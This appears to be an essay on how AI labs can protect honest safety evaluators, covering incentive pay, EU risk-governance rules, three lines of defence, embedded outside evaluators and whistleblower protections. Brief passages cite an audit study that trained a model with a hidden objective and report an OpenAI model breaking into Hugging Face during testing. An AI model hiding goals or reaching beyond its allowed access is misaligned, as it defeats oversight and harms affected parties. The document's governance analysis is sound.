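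Rewarding people for following procedures avoids the problem of luck, because the lab can check straight away whether someone ran a test. Most of what Microsoft reports about its security programme concerns procedures like this. But an employee can finish a training course without learning anything, and an evaluator can run every test on a list without considering what the list leaves out. Digitpatrox reported that one employee found the diversity question Microsoft used alongside its security question "completely insincere and performative". Answers about security may have been more sincere, since engineers can point to things they have fixed. Procedures work best for known dangers, but a lab's newest model may pose unfamiliar ones.

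A lab could also pay staff for each problem they report. Software companies often pay outsiders who find security flaws, through programs called bug bounties. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for moving data between computers, ended their bounty in January 2026 after people sent in too many worthless reports written by AI. Salaried evaluators would abuse the payments less, but they too might split one fault into five or object to a launch for weak reasons. Needless objections waste time, and if most warnings are trivial, executives learn to ignore them and may ignore a serious one too.

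Duflo and colleagues' experiment suggests that accuracy is a better thing to reward. They rechecked a sample of the auditors' readings and, in the second year, based part of the auditors' pay on how closely the two sets matched, so auditors gained nothing by reporting too much pollution or too little. A lab could have a second team retest some models without knowing the first team's results. It could also plant faults and see who finds them. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), training a model to pursue a secret goal and asking four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The researchers were testing methods, not setting pay, but managers could use a similar exercise to identify good evaluators, including those whose real assignments had all been sound models. Evaluators might eventually learn, though, to look mainly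 for the kinds of fault their colleagues tend to plant.

Evaluators could also earn a bonus for good forecasts. Before a second team retests a model, the first evaluator states the probability, q, that the team will find a serious fault. Let x be 1 if the team finds one and 0 if it doesn't. The lab pays

$100,000 × (1 − (q − x)²).

An evaluator who believes the chance is 20 percent can expect $84,000 by writing 20 percent. Writing 5 percent to please a manager lowers the expected payment to $81,750, and writing 50 percent to look vigilant lowers it to $75,000. An honest estimate has the highest expected payment whatever the evaluator believes, so the lab doesn't have to decide in advance whether it wants more objections or fewer.

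The method works only for questions that someone can settle fairly soon, and a second team may miss the same fault as the first. The penalty for understating the probability is also modest. An evaluator who writes 5 percent instead of 20 gives up $2,250 on average, and a manager who controls the next promotion can easily offer more.

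## Can independent risk staff and protected dissent offset these pressures?

An evaluator who reports an unwelcome result may miss a promotion if the manager who decides it is also waiting to launch the product. A lab could reduce that risk by having evaluators report to someone with no product to launch, or by bringing in outsiders whose promotions it doesn't control. Governments could also make it illegal to punish people who raise concerns. Labs would still reward researchers and product managers for speed, but their colleagues could resist them more safely.

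### What the European Union asks of labs

The EU included a version of this idea in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and deals with "systemic risk", which broadly means harm on a very large scale. Commitment 8 of that chapter covers who inside a company is responsible for this risk. *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition, reproduces the full wording (Zacherl, 2025).

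Under Measure 8.1, companies define these responsibilities at every level. The measure describes one arrangement that is presumed to be good enough. A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company handles risk. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and must not also run research or products. Someone like a head of internal audit tells the board whether the system is adequate.

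Keeping the monitoring executive separate helps junior evaluators most. If they report to a chief risk officer, the person who writes their performance reviews doesn't need the launch to go ahead. But the chief risk officer probably owns shares in the company and still answers to a chief executive who may badly need the launch. The conflict of interest remains, but it falls on someone senior enough to have a chance of handling it.

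Under Measure 8.2, a company's leaders make sure that people with these duties have enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly ran short of computing power even though the company had promised it a fixed share. A team that ran short under the code would find it harder to prove that its employer had broken a commitment, because the code calls only for "appropriate" resources.

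Measure 8.3 gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, risk staff who are independent enough to assess models without bias, and anonymous surveys showing that employees feel comfortable raising concerns. Another example is that nobody retaliates against a person for giving the authorities information about systemic risks that the person has reasonable grounds to believe. Retaliation includes "negative evaluations" as well as demotion and dismissal.

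Outsiders usually hear about dismissals, but a slightly worse performance review leaves almost no trace, so it is useful that the drafters named it. However, the drafters' measures are only examples, so a company could run no surveys, or keep the results private, and still claim that its culture was healthy.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the EU's AI Act are binding. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter call the code a tool for complying with the Act. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models, but it doesn't mention a chief risk officer. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta isn't on the list, so it has to show another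 way that it complies with the Act.

The Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can request information, demand access to a model or have one recalled. The Act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For each model, signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report that must explain how they decided to go ahead. Signatories can redact the report only where national security laws require. It is due by the time the model goes on the European market, and sometimes up to 15 working days later, so officials don't approve a launch in advance. Officials could find out fairly easily whether a company has a chief risk officer, but it would be much harder to find out whether that officer's staff get promoted.

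### Three lines of defence

The code's division of duties closely resembles a system that banks widely adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains how AI companies could use it. He divides a company's staff as follows.

| Line | Members at an AI lab | Whom they answer to | Failures they should catch |
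|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers, and the executives above them | The chief executive and the board | Dangers in the models they build |
| Second | Risk, legal and compliance staff, with a chief risk officer | The chief executive and the board's risk committee | Dangers the builders lack the expertise to notice, and poor handling of known ones |
| Third | Internal auditors | The board's audit committee | Dangers no team has taken on, and checks that work only on paper |

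Suppose a research lead tests whether a new model can break into computers and reports that it can't. Someone on the risk team might notice that the model had only an hour to try, and ask for a longer test. An internal auditor would examine the wider practice, including who chose the time limit, whether other teams use the same one, and whether the risk team ever wins this kind of argument. The auditor would report the findings to the board, which can replace the chief executive. Schuett thinks directors need such an ally because most of them work part-time and depend on executives for information.

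Schuett found in 2022 that big technology companies already had internal auditors, though these auditors often neglected AI's risks to society. Smaller labs usually had none. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he made a fuller case for internal auditors but acknowledged that they slow work down, that senior managers can capture them, and that their value depends on their ability to spot bad practice.

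*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that outside checks on AI companies mostly cover a few technical dangers and largely miss how companies use their models internally before release. Internal auditors could fill this gap. Incidents can happen long before customers can use a model, as when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during testing.

Internal auditors have more protection than most evaluators because they answer to the board. But the company still pays them, and an auditor who hopes to move into management has a reason to stay on good terms with managers.

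There is far more evidence that companies use the three lines than that the system works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75 percent said their organisation followed the system. He found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The closest was a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. They may have been right, or just wanted to believe that the audit was worthwhile. Many companies with three lines have also had scandals, although they may have run the system badly.

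Research on banks better supports a narrower claim. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower risk of extreme losses. Cautious banks may have been more willing to appoint powerful risk officers, which could explain part of the difference. Still, a lab that wants its risk staff to have influence should probably consider their pay and rank as well as their place on the organisation chart.

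### What risk staff can miss

Several of the criticisms of the three lines of defense model that Schuett reviews would apply to an AI lab. First-line staff have often earned more by making profits than by reducing risks, and adding a second and third line doesn't change that. Risk staff may know less about the work than the people they are supposed to challenge, or spend so much time with them that they adopt their attitudes. They may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

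Some critics worry that separate risk staff make everyone else less careful. A researcher who knows an evaluator will examine the model next week may not look into an odd result, and the evaluator may in turn rely on auditors.

Three lines of defense can miss more faults than one careful team if each line relaxes because the others are there. Suppose a lab's models contain 100 serious faults, and a single careful team would catch 90 of them. The lab replaces that team with three lines, each of which catches 70 percent of the faults that reach it, so only about 3 faults get through. If each line relaxes and catches only half, 12 or 13 get through, compared with 10 for the single team. The three lines do better than the single team as long as each catches at least 54 percent.

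Missing information is harder to offset. If the first line's records leave out 10 of the 100 faults and the other lines rely on those records, at least 10 will get through however good the evaluators and auditors are. A lab could avoid this by letting risk staff run their own experiments, which requires computing power as well as access to the models.

Nobody seems to have measured whether researchers at a frontier lab become less careful when a separate team checks their work. Schuett and the EU's drafters try to prevent this by making research and product executives responsible for the risks they create. Schuett also advises against giving the second line's duties to a lab's technical safety or ethics teams, because they rarely see risk management as their job. But if a lab still promotes research leads only for research progress, it has given them a duty it doesn't reward, which is the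 kind of task people neglect in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

### Evaluators from outside the company

An outside evaluator doesn't depend on the lab for a promotion. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible US legislation and includes "embedded evaluators" as one of five principles, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on how fast companies advance AI. Embedded evaluators work for another organisation but have roughly the same access to the lab as its employees. Amodei had already promised to admit some to Anthropic in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

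Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that a tester can't learn about from the model itself, such as whether monitors cover every copy of it. Apollo has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator and stands to gain if labs accept this argument, but the break-in supports the argument.

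In October 2026, six people from METR, the non-profit that had helped to investigate the break-in, moved into Anthropic's offices. They have company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, as IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic's managers therefore can't deny these evaluators a raise, and the evaluators lose no money if a model comes out late.

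Six people can do only so much at a company with 5,300 employees, since each would have to keep track of nearly 900. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR has only about 35 staff in total and accepts free use of the labs' models for research. Gyges also says that some of the staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR acknowledges. Gyges's simplest objection is that Anthropic can ask METR to leave, whereas a bank can't opt out of government supervision.

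METR's published reviews are some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly with AI labs to criticise them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could tolerate both findings. A recommendation to stop training a valuable model would be a harder test of METR's independence and of Anthropic's willingness to keep working with it.

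Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to cut material in categories set in advance. These include customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how Anthropic designs its models, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic also decides what falls within the categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

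METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers can't check much of its reasoning.

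Even an evaluator who can see all the evidence needs a standard to judge it by. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because nobody has a settled way to measure it. An evaluator can often say only that the evidence looks thin, whereas an accountant can show that a company has broken a rule. Executives can dismiss an opinion more easily than a broken rule, which weakens the standing of risk staff both inside and outside the lab.

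Outside evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on risk. This could matter to employees worried about their jobs. After OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak over his contacts with METR, employees will probably be more open with evaluators if they have clear written rules about what they may say.

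Outside evaluators may still be thinking about their next job. METR pays non-profit salaries, and the labs it assesses can offer an experienced evaluator far more. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied credit analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not of the other companies they covered.

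The prospect of a better job can also make people tougher. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues studied lawyers at the US markets regulator in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). Those who later joined law firms that defended clients against the regulator had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show their ability. An evaluator who wants to work at Anthropic is more like the credit analyst, because they are reviewing the company they hope to join.

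Banking has a partial remedy for this too. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have recently overseen. Anthropic, which compares its evaluators to bank examiners, could promise not to hire any of them for a year after they finish. The problem is worse for the lab's own risk staff, whose next job is often elsewhere in the company, and a waiting period can't solve it for them.

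Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first made his proposal. A law requiring labs to give evaluators access would answer part of that objection. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, though the White House may oppose it, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Anthropic has promised to suggest by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. Public funding and a legal right of entry would address Gyges's complaint that a lab can make its evaluators leave.

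### Reporting channels and whistleblower laws

Employees sometimes need a way to report a concern when their own manager won't listen. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give monthly updates to the person who made a report while it investigates. It must also share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any who are accused in the report, so a manager can't keep a warning sent through this channel from reaching them.

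The law, which took effect in January 2026, also forbids retaliation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This matters because an employer can nearly always find another fault in someone's work. The law also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, which limits what a lab could achieve with exit terms like OpenAI's old ones.

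The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other researchers who find a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law. A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

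An evaluator who thinks a test needs two more weeks usually can't show anything that definite. Yet caution at a lab usually means asking for more time, and a manager who resents the request can give the evaluator a lower rating without breaking this law.

Legal protection also depends on whom employees tell. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to deal with the problem. It doesn't mention journalists or non-profit evaluators, so Korbak's conversations with METR would probably have fallen outside it even if they had concerned a catastrophic risk. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements the law will affect how other states and countries govern AI. If California added a clear rule for employees who speak to embedded evaluators, other governments could usefully copy it.

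The EU's whistleblower directive protects more of a person's career. It forbids employers to withhold a promotion, give a negative performance assessment or write a bad reference because of a protected report. It also covers blacklisting, in which companies in an industry agree not to hire someone. Since August 2026 it has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. They can report directly to the authorities, and can go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

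But OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, which is no longer in the EU, so most of their employees are unlikely to benefit from the directive. Like SB 53, the directive also offers little protection to people who object to a decision that is hasty but legal.

Legal protection may not be enough to save a whistleblower's career. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Among the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Many of these cases date from before 2002, when Congress strengthened protection for staff at listed companies. People who reported anonymously may also have fared better.

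Dyck and colleagues also found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. Many healthcare frauds cheat the government, and American law lets people who report them claim a share of what it recovers. SB 53 allows employees who win in court to recover their legal fees but offers no reward. A reward could make up for a damaged career, though it might also tempt people to take a weak case to the authorities before giving colleagues a chance to fix the problem.

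### How the labs compare

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. OpenAI had announced no similar plan by mid-October, according to IT之家, although Sam Altman had praised Amodei's proposal. Less intrusive checks have wider support. Early in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a trial assessment, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

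Anthropic's internal arrangements look less independent. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. At the time, it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. An executive who also runs research wouldn't fit the arrangement the EU's drafters presume is adequate. Anthropic could still comply by giving the monitoring role to someone else or by showing that another structure works equally well.

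OpenAI comes closer to the European pattern in one respect, because its senior risk specialists report to a head of safety. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has had an internal audit department for years. But an evaluator still can't tell from these arrangements whether a well-founded objection will help or hurt them at their next review.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has outside experts grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta Ds. The July 2025 edition reported that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its whistleblowing policy in full, and had done so only after the press revealed the terms it set for departing employees.

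These grades cover much more than internal governance, and both editions came out before METR moved into Anthropic and before OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff. The grades also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI had a published policy, but a dispute still arose over whether it had dismissed people for speaking to outside evaluators.

Competition for staff may push labs to improve these safeguards. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that rivals almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. He is describing his own company's influence, so he may overstate it. But sought-after researchers could ask in the same way for a risk officer who doesn't run research, or for published results from the anonymous staff surveys that the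 EU's drafters suggest.
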